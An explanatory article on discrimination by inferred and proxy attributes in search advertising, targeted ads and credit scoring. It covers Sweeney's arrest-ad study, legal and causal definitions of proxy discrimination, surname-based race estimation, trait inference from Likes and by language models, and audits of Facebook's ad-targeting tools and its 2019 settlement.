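# Discrimination by Inferred Attributes in Search, Advertising and Credit Scoring

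## What it means to be sorted by an inferred attribute

Search engines, advertising platforms and lenders infer people's attributes from data such as names, addresses and click histories, and then act on those inferences. A Google search for Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, brought up an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", although the company behind the ad held no arrest record for her. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) showed that such ads appeared more often beside names common among black Americans than beside names common among white Americans. A search triggered the ad by matching a first and last name, without anyone having entered a person's race.

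### From data to different treatment

Ads, search results and loan offers all result from the same four steps. A system collects data about a person. It uses the data to estimate something it cannot observe directly, such as whether the person will click or repay. It turns the estimate into a rank or a score so that it can compare people or ads. A firm or its software then treats people differently according to the score.

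| Field | Data | Estimate | Ranking or score | Different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Words of the query, location, past clicks | How likely a page or ad is to interest the searcher | Position on the results page | What the searcher reads, including what appears beside a person's name |
| Advertising | Browsing history, address, purchases | Chance of a click or a sale; sometimes membership of a group | Place in an auction among advertisers | Who sees an ad for a job, a flat or a loan |
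| Credit | Payment records, loan application | Chance of default | Credit score | Approval, size of the loan, interest rate |

The person affected by the sorting is not always the person who uses the system. An employer who looks up an applicant sees the ad about an arrest, and the applicant may never learn that it appeared.

### Protected attributes, inferred attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. The list varies by field and country. *Classification situations* (Fourcade and Healy, 2013) lists race, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status among the protected grounds in US housing. US credit law also covers age, marital status and receipt of public assistance.

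An inferred attribute is a trait that a person has not stated but that a system estimates from other data. The trait may be protected, as when software guesses race from a surname, or unprotected, as when a retailer guesses that a household is about to move. Even a wrong guess can determine how the person is treated.

A proxy is a variable that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it in a decision. A proxy can be a single item or several combined. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé and a person's browsing history as two examples of data that can indicate gender.

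The word "proxy" is ambiguous, as Tschantz (2022) shows with two sentences in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a correlation, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a particular model does. Tschantz therefore distinguishes a variable's capacity to recreate the protected attribute, the model's actual use of that variable to produce its output, and the "bottom line impact", an association between the output and the attribute. A model can be given a variable with high capacity and ignore it. It can also use a proxy while the gap between groups comes from another part of the model. Capacity is a matter of degree, and so many variables have a little of it that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and object to almost any of them as a proxy.

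An analyst can check whether a variable does stand in for a protected attribute, and not only whether it could, by fitting a pricing model twice. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains, the first fit leaves the protected attribute out and the second includes it. If the coefficient on postcode, for example, changes between the two, postcode had been picking up part of the missing attribute's influence. The check needs data on the protected attribute, which many firms do not hold.

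With these terms it is possible to separate three situations that talk of "biased algorithms" tends to run together.

A system may infer a protected attribute and use it. Lyon (2005), in *Surveillance as Social Sorting*, cites a report that the US data company Acxiom matched names against demographic data to produce codes such as "B" for black and "J" for Jewish. A retailer that sent worse offers to everyone coded "B" would be acting on race, even though no customer had stated their race and some codes would be wrong.

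A system may instead use a proxy without representing the trait anywhere. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans to predict who will have trouble repaying. The data contain nothing about skin colour, and the system learns to use postcode as a predictor. Where ethnic groups live in different districts, one group then fares worse, even though the model has no race variable.

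A system may also predict something else, such as clicks, and still produce results that differ by group. Sweeney describes how Google chose among several texts that an advertiser had supplied for the same search. The texts started with equal weight, and those that drew more clicks gained weight and appeared more often. If viewers clicked on ads containing the word "arrest" more often beside some names than beside others, the ads shown would come to differ by race without anyone instructing the system to do this. Sweeney raises this as a possible explanation of the arrest ads but did not establish it.

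The bank also predicts "something else", namely default, so we need a rule to distinguish using a proxy from merely producing an unequal result. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz offer one. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) restates it in causal terms, saying that proxy discrimination occurs when a variable predicts the outcome because the protected attribute is itself causally linked to that outcome, perhaps through something the firm does not measure. Suppose a postcode predicts default only because its residents are mostly black and employers underpay black workers. Using the postcode is then proxy discrimination under this rule. If the postcode instead predicts default because the local factory closed, using it is not proxy discrimination under the rule, even when most of the residents who lose out are black. A lender who sees only postcodes and defaults cannot tell which case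 applies.

### Terms from law and economics

Under US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact means that a neutral rule has an unequal effect without justification. The Supreme Court contrasted them in a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*. vLex's *Supreme Court Upholds 'Disparate Impact' Under The FHA* quotes the Court as saying that a disparate treatment claim requires proof of a "discriminatory intent or motive", whereas a claim of disparate impact targets a practice that harms minorities disproportionately and lacks a legitimate reason.

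The European counterparts to the US terms are direct and indirect discrimination. Article 2 of EU Directive 2000/43, which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines both (Better Regulation, *Concept of discrimination*, 2000). Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of origin. Indirect discrimination means that an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a justification. These terms match the US ones closely but not exactly, because the European definition of direct discrimination depends on the grounds of the treatment and does not mention intent.

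Pricing by an inferred race code is disparate treatment. Click prediction looks more like disparate impact, if the law covers it at all. Opinion divides on proxies. According to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), a company that unintentionally discriminates by proxy will usually have committed indirect discrimination, and this is probably more common than "masking", in which a company deliberately uses a postal code to hide an ethnic exclusion. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) allows a harsher reading, in which a model trained on surnames, ZIP codes and occupations arguably amounts to disparate treatment because they can carry the same information as the protected attribute. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) finds no clear legal test in the United States. His examples are a lender that rejects applicants from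 a particular high school and an employer whose software marks down people who take paternity leave.

Economists classify discrimination by its reason. Taste-based discrimination comes from preference or prejudice and costs the firm money. In statistical discrimination, the firm judges an individual by the average of a group because it lacks better information about the individual. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Fintech, AI, and discrimination* points out that this can raise profits if the stereotype is accurate. Even then, a person who differs from the average still has a complaint. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious woman who never considered giving up her career for family reasons, but whose employer hesitates to promote her because more women than men do so. Her employer may be right about the averages and still be treating her differently because of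 her sex.

### Sorting as a social process

Credit scores and ad rankings are statistical discrimination that machines carry out repeatedly on whole populations. Sociologists and communication scholars studied this repetition early, and the word "sorting" comes from their work.

In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described a system that gathers and shares information from people's daily lives as citizens, employees and consumers. Its purpose is to "coordinate and control their access to the goods and services" of modern life (quoted in Zimmer, 2006, *Panoptic sorting…with a twist of lime*). It sorts people by their "estimated value or worth" (from the book's first page, quoted in Crawford, 2022, *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort*). Gandy's *Consumer Protection in Cyberspace* (2011) later explained that identification establishes who someone is, classification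 assigns them to a category, and evaluation gives them an economic value. Errors can enter at each stage, but Gandy's main worry was "cumulative disadvantage", in which a poor score in one setting worsens a person's position in the next, and the burden falls on people already disadvantaged by race, class or gender.

David Lyon used the term "social sorting" to shift the emphasis from individuals to groups. His example is Canadian marketing data that divided neighbourhoods into clusters, from "Urban Elite" to "Big City Stress", which had very high unemployment and a "significant but mixed 'ethnic' presence". Marketers gave valuable clusters special deals and gave others less information and worse service. Lyon called the codes "invisible doors" but denied that they were the result of a conspiracy. A cluster such as "Big City Stress" is not a protected group, and its members do not know that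 they belong to it. Anti-discrimination law gives them little protection unless the cluster also tracks race or another protected trait.

Fourcade and Healy applied the idea to lending. Max Weber had tied class to people's chances in markets, and they argue that credit scores now directly determine those chances. A "classification situation" is a position in the credit market that shapes what a person can do in life. Lenders once divided people into those who could borrow and those who could not, usually by race and sometimes by whole neighbourhood, a practice known as redlining. Scoring instead places people on a scale that sets the price each pays to borrow. In the 1970s, US government institutions endorsed scoring as a neutral method that would end race-based discrimination, and score designers left out race and gender.

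Fourcade and Healy's evidence is mixed. Among the poorest fifth of US households, the share with a bank transaction account rose from 56% to 75% between 1989 and 2007. But the traits that scores record are unevenly spread across groups, so a neutral formula can still have a disparate impact, and insurers, landlords and employers have also adopted the scores. In *Categories All the Way Down* (2017), they add that when markets share data and methods, a person's positions in those markets begin to converge. Gandy's cumulative disadvantage could then arise without prejudice at any step.

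### Two kinds of harm

Sorting people by an inferred attribute can cause allocative or representational harm. Allocative harm is the loss of a good or an opportunity, such as a loan, a lower interest rate or the chance to see a job ad. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, such as when ads suggest that people with certain names have been arrested. One ad can cause both harms, as when Sweeney asks the reader to imagine competing for a job while such an ad appears beside their own name but not beside their rivals' names. Anyone who searches the name can see the insult, but a lost job is much harder to trace to the ad because the applicant would have to prove that the employer relied on it.

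### What an audit study can establish

Outsiders rarely see the data or code behind a ranking, but they can test it with an audit study, in which they send matched inputs to a system and compare the outputs. Sweeney drew on a 2003 field experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job postings with virtually identical résumés, some with names common among white Americans and others with names common among black Americans. The résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, and since the qualifications matched, the names must have caused the difference.

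Tschantz's notation shows why that conclusion is stronger than one drawn from ordinary records. Let P be an input, such as a name, and Ŷ the system's output. Pr(Ŷ = y | P = p) is the probability of outcome y among people named p. Those people may also differ from people with other names in income, address or schooling, any of which could explain their results. Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p)) is the probability of outcome y when a tester sets the name to p and leaves the other inputs as they were. Because only the name changes, any difference that remains is an effect of the name.

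If changing only the name changes the result, the difference is an effect of the name and not strictly of race, because a first name can also suggest age or social class. A null result likewise applies only to names, since a lender's model that ignores them may still use postcodes.

Outside testers usually cannot determine what inside a system caused the results they see. Sweeney lists several mechanisms that could have produced the arrest ads. The advertiser might have supplied the arrest texts mainly for black-identifying names. It might instead have supplied the same texts for everyone, and Google's system might have learned from viewers' clicks to show the arrest texts more often with those names. Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery might have favoured texts it had already loaded, or several of these mechanisms might have combined. The advertiser told Sweeney that it had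 assigned texts by last name and not by first name, but a tester who sees only the finished page cannot check that statement. The cause matters legally because choosing the texts by race would be disparate treatment, while learning from clicks would probably not be. Identifying it requires access to the advertiser's instructions, the click records or the delivery system itself.

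## How systems infer protected traits, and why deleting the trait is not enough

A surname and an address are often enough to estimate a person's race. The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta uses it to estimate the race of its users from surname and zip code, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The formula is:

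P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

To estimate a person's race from their surname and where they live, an analyst multiplies two numbers for each race. The first is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race, and the second is the share of all people of that race who live in that place. The analyst then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

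Suppose a person has a surname whose holders are 40% black and 60% white, and lives in a neighbourhood that holds 0.03% of the country's black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for black and 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for white. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.00018, gives a two-thirds probability that the person is black and a one-third probability that they are white, whereas the surname alone made white more likely.

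The address can also mislead. If the same person moves to a neighbourhood where the two shares are swapped, the estimate falls to 18% black. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) found that BISG systematically classified minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods as white. On balanced samples of Florida and North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, BISG was right 68.2% of the time. Language models using names reached 84.7% without additional training data, and 86.7% when also given details such as party registration.

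### From likes to language models

Before language models, inferring traits from behaviour required a large group of people whose traits the researcher already knew. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 US volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and Likes, with an average of about 170 Likes each. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They compressed the columns into 100 components, which capture the Likes that tend to occur together, and fitted a regression to predict each trait from the components. They tested the regressions on users whose data they had not used for fitting.

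Given one black and one white user picked at random, the model could tell from their Likes which was which 95% of the time. The figure was 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and straight men, and 82% for Christians and Muslims. Hardly any of this accuracy came from Likes that explicitly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages. The model relied on popular pages such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives", each of which was modest evidence, so avoiding the explicit pages would have done little to hide a user's orientation.

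These percentages describe pairs of people, and a firm that labels individuals will do much worse when a trait is rare. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. If a firm's cut-off correctly flagged 80% of gay men and wrongly flagged 20% of straight men, which is roughly consistent with a score of 88%, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men in a group of 1,000. About 85% of the men it flagged would be straight. An advertiser might not mind, since the flagged group would still have more than three times the usual share of gay men.

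*Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes research that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 users, rather than from Likes. Income is harder to infer. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of at most 0.43 between actual income and income predicted from the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans, so the predictions accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in income.

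Someone who uses a language model to infer traits no longer needs a training set. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who gives a ready-made, unmodified model a prompt containing someone's text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

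Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct across eight attributes, which did not include race. It scored 97.8% on sex, 91.5% on relationship status, 78.3% on age and 62.5% on income. The researchers labelled the profiles by reading them, without asking the people who had written them, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers on traits those readers could make out. GPT-4 did the work at about a hundredth of the human cost.

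Research has been slow to measure this kind of indirect inference. *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of the research on privacy risks from language models dealt with it, and *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets. More recently, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably identify people's politics even from discussions that were not explicitly political. Combining the guesses from many texts by the same user raised accuracy substantially.

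Two other recent tests try to separate inference from lucky guessing. On a forum where most users are men, a model can score well by always answering "male". *GraphProfiler* (2026) therefore tells the model not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when the texts do not support a conclusion. *InferPriv* (2026) allows three guesses from a single outgoing message and does not count a practical request, such as a need for transport, as a private attribute.

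None of these experiments involved a lender or an advertising platform. They establish what Tschantz calls capacity, not use.

### Why deleting the trait fails

Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in postcode 1, and everyone else lives in postcode 2. A lender approves all applicants from postcode 1 and rejects the rest. The approval rate is 80% for group A and 20% for group B, even though the lender never recorded anyone's group and so has no group variable to delete.

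Deleting the postcode as well may not help, because many weak proxies together can predict a trait as well as one strong proxy. A favourite shop or television programme might point to a person's correct group only 60% of the time, and an auditor would be unlikely to worry about any one such item. But if the groups are of equal size and the items' errors are independent, a majority vote of 25 items is right about 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 items about 98%. Items in real records overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly. Kosinski and colleagues found that each further Like improved their predictions by less than the one before.

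A model can learn to use proxies for a protected trait without anyone programming it to. If the trait helps predict the outcome, a model fitted to past cases makes fewer errors by giving weight to variables that stand in for it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call this "virtually inevitable" when the trait carries predictive information that no neutral variable in the data captures more directly. Removing the obvious proxies then shifts the weight to less obvious ones. For example, an insurer's model without genetic test results or family history could draw on viewing habits, spending and location data.

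More data can sometimes reduce a model's reliance on stand-ins for a protected trait. Sex, for example, predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. An insurer that records sudden stops measures careful driving more directly, so stand-ins for sex add less to its model's predictions.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, show deletion failing on a real dataset. They removed gender from the records of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, treating a prediction of high income as a loan approval. The tree's first question was about relationship status. Two of the possible answers were "husband" and "wife", so the data still revealed most people's gender.

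Deleting explicit mentions of a trait from text is also not enough to hide it. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial anonymiser, which removed places, ages, dates and similar details but left many indirect clues. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, still far higher than one would expect from text with every place name removed. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell by 41 points where a human reader could most easily find the answer in the original text, but by only 14 points where the reader had to reason from context.

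### Three definitions of proxy discrimination

A model can contain proxies without discriminating by proxy, and scholars draw the line in different places.

Under Prince and Schwarcz's legal definition, a firm discriminates by proxy when it uses a variable that predicts the outcome at least partly because of its link to a protected attribute, and this use disproportionately harms a protected group. The firm need not intend the harm or know about it. Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA genetic variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to come from affected families. If the insurer could control for genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Controlling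 for race would probably leave its predictive power intact, so under this definition the insurer is not discriminating by proxy for race, even though most of those who pay more may be black.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of what causes what. The analyst marks some variables that the protected attribute influences as proxies, meaning that they should not affect the decision. A score R is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any value leaves the distribution of scores unchanged:

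Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

Testers change the name on an application, a proxy for race, because they cannot change a person's race in an experiment.

Under their definition, leaving out a proxy is enough if the proxy does not affect any other variable the model uses. Suppose instead that the proxy, P, describes a neighbourhood and affects applicants' savings, X, by an amount β for each unit of P. A model that scores people by λX, where λ is the weight on savings, still includes the neighbourhood's influence on X. To remove it, the lender has to keep P in the model and subtract its effect, so that the score is R = λ(X − βP). Estimating β is difficult because race may affect both neighbourhood and savings, and an ordinary regression of savings on neighbourhood would mix race's influence with the neighbourhood's.

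Kilbertus and colleagues also define the opposite label, a "resolving variable", which the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as fair. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. An analyst who treats department choice as resolving will see no discrimination in that gap. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal structures, one with discrimination that no resolving variable excuses and one without, can produce identical data, so an analyst cannot always tell them apart using statistics calculated from the records alone.

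Datta and colleagues look inside the program. They search for an intermediate step whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final decision. They measure the association between the step's result X and the attribute Z as:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the uncertainty remaining about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect proxy. It requires X and Z to predict each other, since otherwise almost any large set of inputs would count as a proxy. Influence is the chance that the decision changes when one person's result at that step is replaced with a randomly chosen person's. In the postcode example, with groups of equal size, the association is 0.16 and the influence is 0.5.

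Examining the steps inside a program can reveal a proxy that is not visible in its outcomes. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that uses zip codes to favour white applicants but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. The offers then show no association with race, yet the program still contains a step that separates applicants by race. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a large number of weak proxies scattered through a program, which is how the 60% items above would work. The method also requires access to the code.

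### When the proxy is also a real cause

Income tests all three definitions. It differs between racial groups, so it can act as a proxy, and it also affects whether someone can repay a loan. Suppose that two groups are of equal size, that 70% of group A and 30% of group B have high incomes, and that borrowers default at these rates:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 10% |
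| Group B | 10% | 15% |
| Both groups together | 6.5% | 13.5% |

A lender who does not know anyone's group sees a gap of 7 percentage points in default rates between high and low earners. Within each group, the gap is only 5 points. The other 2 points arise because low earners are more often in group B, whose members default more at every income level, perhaps because they have less saved.

Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, those 2 points make the use of income partly proxy discrimination, and the other 5 do not. If the two groups had the same default rates at each level of income, using income would not be proxy discrimination at all under this definition. A lender who approved only high earners would still accept 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so a disparate impact claim would remain possible. This definition takes the most account of income's real effect on repayment, but the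 phrase "at least in part" sets no threshold for how much proxy power is too much. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time, as courts and developers learn more about particular variables.

Under the definitions of Kilbertus and colleagues, whether a lender may use income depends on how the analyst labels it. If the analyst calls income a resolving variable, the lender may use it freely. If the analyst calls it a proxy, the score must stay the same whatever the applicant earns, and the lender loses a real predictor of default. Income's effect on repayment cannot show which label is right, because the formula for proxy discrimination includes the score and the proxy but not repayment. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes marking the variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

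In the program analysis, income has an association of 0.06 with group and, if the lender approves only high earners, an influence of 0.5. Whether that counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds the analyst chooses. Even if it does count, Datta and colleagues leave a human to judge whether the use is acceptable. They found a similar case in 125 Japanese credit applications. After they removed gender, the decision tree's first question was whether the applicant had a job, which was more closely associated with gender than the tree's final decisions were. They suggest that a lender could defend this question as a business necessity, but they thought the relationship question in the income data would probably not be acceptable.

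The legal test and the program analysis both require each applicant's protected attribute, which firms delete to appear neutral. Prince and Schwarcz propose that the law allow, and perhaps require, firms to collect it. A lender without it has to estimate it with a method such as BISG, and any errors in the estimate carry over into the check.

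## Advertisers' choice of audience: exclusions, uploaded lists and lookalikes

Before a platform such as Facebook or Google shows an ad, the advertiser chooses who may see it. This step is called audience selection, and each of its four main tools lets the advertiser exclude a protected group.

| Tool | What the advertiser supplies | What the platform infers | How a group can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
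| Attributes and interests | Choices from a menu, to include or exclude | Which users have each attribute, judging by their activity | The advertiser excludes a label common in the group, or requires one that is rare in it |
| Location | A city, a postcode, or a point and a radius | Where each user lives or has recently been | The advertiser picks areas where few of the group live |
| Customer list | Names, phone numbers, email addresses | Which accounts belong to the people listed | The list contains few of the group |
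| Lookalike audience | A sample of people, often existing customers | What the sample has in common and which other users resemble it | The sample contains few of the group, and the platform finds more people like the sample |

### Housing ads that excluded an inferred ethnicity

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought a Facebook ad aimed at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes. Facebook did not ask its users about their race. It inferred the affinity labels from the pages and posts that people had liked or engaged with, and it argued that an affinity was therefore not a race, although its menu listed the labels under "Demographics". The labels could serve as proxies for race, but imperfect ones, since some black users would not have had the African-American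 label and some white users would.

Facebook also defended the option to exclude groups, saying that an advertiser might, for example, run a campaign in English without the Hispanic group to compare its performance with one in Spanish. But in November 2016, Fortune (2016) reported, the company promised to disable the labels for housing, job and credit ads.

ProPublica repeated the test in 2017 with an ad for a fictional flat. Facebook had renamed the label to "multicultural affinity" and moved it from "Demographics" to "Behaviors", but it still approved the ad within minutes. The reporters then bought dozens of rental ads that excluded other groups, including Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high-school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved them all within three minutes, except for an ad that excluded people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22.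 Another ad used no personal labels and instead selected the Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half of the residents were non-Hispanic white people.

Facebook blamed a "technical failure" and said its system had flagged millions of other ads. The reporters deleted each of the 2017 ads as soon as Facebook approved it, so their test measured how well Facebook checked ads, not how often real landlords excluded people.

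### What advertisers can still do without the sensitive labels

Even an effective ban would have blocked only one of many ways to reach the same audience. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, argued that regulators should judge an ad by the audience the advertiser ends up with. An advertiser's intent is hard to observe, and a careless advertiser can exclude as many people as a malicious one. A ban on particular options also covers only those that someone has thought to ban.

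Their measure compares how often an advertiser selects people inside and outside a group:

r = (share of relevant people in the group who are in the audience) / (share of relevant people outside the group who are in the audience)

disparity = max(r, 1/r)

A disparity of 1 means that the advertiser selects both groups at the same rate. Speicher and colleagues suggest treating anything above 1.25 as discriminatory, in line with the "80% rule" for disparate impact. Selecting 8% of one group and 10% of the other gives a disparity of 1.25.

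"Relevant" people are those who would find the ad useful, so an ad for men's clothes can go mostly to men without counting as discriminatory. The experiments relied on the assumption that the relevant people had the same make-up as the general population. That is reasonable for an ad for a flat to rent, but an employer seeking welders would probably dispute it.

**Attributes and interests.** Facebook kept more than 1,100 standard attributes for each US user, plus hundreds of thousands of narrower interests. To see how these tracked race, the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose public records include race, and recorded Facebook's estimate of how many people on each list had each attribute. Black voters were 7.1 times as likely as others to have the African-American affinity label. They were also 6.4 times as likely to have the label "very liberal" and 4.9 times as likely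 to have an interest in online games. An advertiser who required the label "very conservative" would have selected other voters at about 5.6 times the rate of black voters.

The narrower interests could be just as lopsided. Women made up 90% of the people interested in the magazine *Marie Claire*, against 54% of US Facebook users, a disparity of 7.7. Facebook's suggestions helped advertisers find such interests. The researchers started from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, and followed successive suggestions to "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

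**Customer lists.** An advertiser can sort people by race before uploading a list to Facebook. Speicher and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 voters with each of several traits and uploaded only their names and contact details. Facebook matched between 57% and 71% of each list to users it could show ads to. Removing sensitive options from the targeting menu cannot prevent this kind of targeting, because an advertiser who uploads a list does not use the menu.

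An uploaded list can also be more accurate than the platform's own labels. Among the matched voters, only 29% of those registered as Asian had Facebook's Asian-American affinity label, while 83% of those registered as black had the African-American label. Excluding people by affinity label would have missed most of the Asian voters, but using a list built from the voter file would not. Eight states released voters' race at the time.

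**Lookalike audiences.** Facebook ranked everyone in a country by similarity to the advertiser's sample, and the advertiser chose how far down the ranking to go. From each sample of 10,000 voters, the researchers built five audiences of about 4.2 million people each, starting with the most similar 2% of US users. The African-American affinity label was 5.5 times as common in the sample of black voters as in the country as a whole, compared with 5.2 times in the closest lookalike audience and 5.1 times in the next one. Of all the lookalike audiences built from samples of a single ethnic group, only one had a disparity below 1.25. A small biased sample could therefore lead Facebook to select a biased audience of millions.

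Speicher and colleagues ran no ads and built their samples to be as biased as possible, so they showed what an advertiser could do without measuring actual practice.

### The 2018 charges and the 2019 settlement

In September 2018 a trade union, a law firm and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, against Facebook and ten employers. According to the ACLU's *Facebook EEOC Complaints*, the employers had used the much simpler method of showing job ads only to men. *ACLU: Facebook allows gender-biased job ads on its platform* (Ortutay, 2018) gives the example of an ad for police jobs in Greensboro, North Carolina, aimed at "men ages 25 to 35" who lived or had recently been near Philadelphia.

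These ads required no inference about sex. According to the complaint, quoted in JURIST's *ACLU files complaint against Facebook for discriminatory job ads* (2018), Facebook asked users for their gender when they opened an account and then let advertisers select "All", "Male" or "Female". In 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken federal law with job ads on Facebook. The ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law* lists the seven employers, all of which had excluded older workers and three of which had also excluded women. The finding opened settlement talks and was not a court judgment.

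Facebook itself settled in March 2019, resolving the ACLU's charges together with four other cases. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) sets out a separate system for creating housing, job and credit ads, with these limits:

- Advertisers could no longer select people by age, gender or multicultural affinity.
- They could not select ZIP codes, and any area had to extend at least 15 miles from an address or city centre.
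- Facebook would remove other options that described protected groups or appeared to relate to them.
- The lookalike tool would stop using age, gender, religious views, ZIP code and similar information.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) sets out the detailed terms for housing ads. Facebook denied wrongdoing and paid the housing groups $1.95 million. It agreed to remove interests whose names described a protected group or appeared to be associated with one, and advertisers could use the remaining interests only to include people, not to exclude them. An interest in online games could stay because its name is neutral, however strongly it tracked race in North Carolina. The agreement also placed no limits on uploaded customer lists.

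The revised lookalike tool, "Special Ad Audience", ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and stated romantic interest. It could still use their profession, field of study and behaviour, including the pages and apps they used. Kosinski and colleagues had predicted race and sex from this kind of data. The parties foresaw a possible problem, and Facebook agreed to study how the new tool affected ad delivery by gender.

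### The audit of Special Ad Audiences

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether ignoring those traits made the audiences less skewed. They made samples of 10,000 New York voters, ranging from 0% to 100% men. From each sample they created one lookalike audience and one Special Ad audience, each containing 1% of the US population. They showed the same plain ad for Google's search engine to both audiences and compared Facebook's reports of who had seen it.

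The two tools gave similar results. When the sample was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad with the lookalike audience and 91.2% with the Special Ad audience. When the sample was all men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. Samples from a single age band produced the same pattern. When the sample was voters aged 18 to 24, the people who saw the ad were about 22 on average with both tools.

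These figures combine the effects of the choice of audience and Facebook's later choice of whom to show the ad to, which can skew who sees an ad even without any targeting. For example, an ad aimed at a lookalike audience built from a sample that was half men was delivered to about 70% men. This affects the individual figures more than the comparison between the two tools, because both used the same ad and delivery system.

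Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers had to estimate it. They got Facebook's estimate of how many North Carolina users in an audience an ad could reach, then excluded a list of 900,000 black or white voters and noted how far the estimate fell. The drop showed how many of the listed voters had been in the audience.

| Sample | Tool | Share of listed black voters in the audience | Share of listed white voters in the audience |
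|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The Special Ad audiences in this test had a higher disparity than the lookalikes by Speicher and colleagues' measure (5.1 against 3.8 for the black sample, and 3.4 against 2.5 for the white one). When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 samples of each race, the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed than the lookalikes. Together, these results suggest that the change from lookalikes to Special Ad audiences made little difference. Most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists, so the evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on sex and age.

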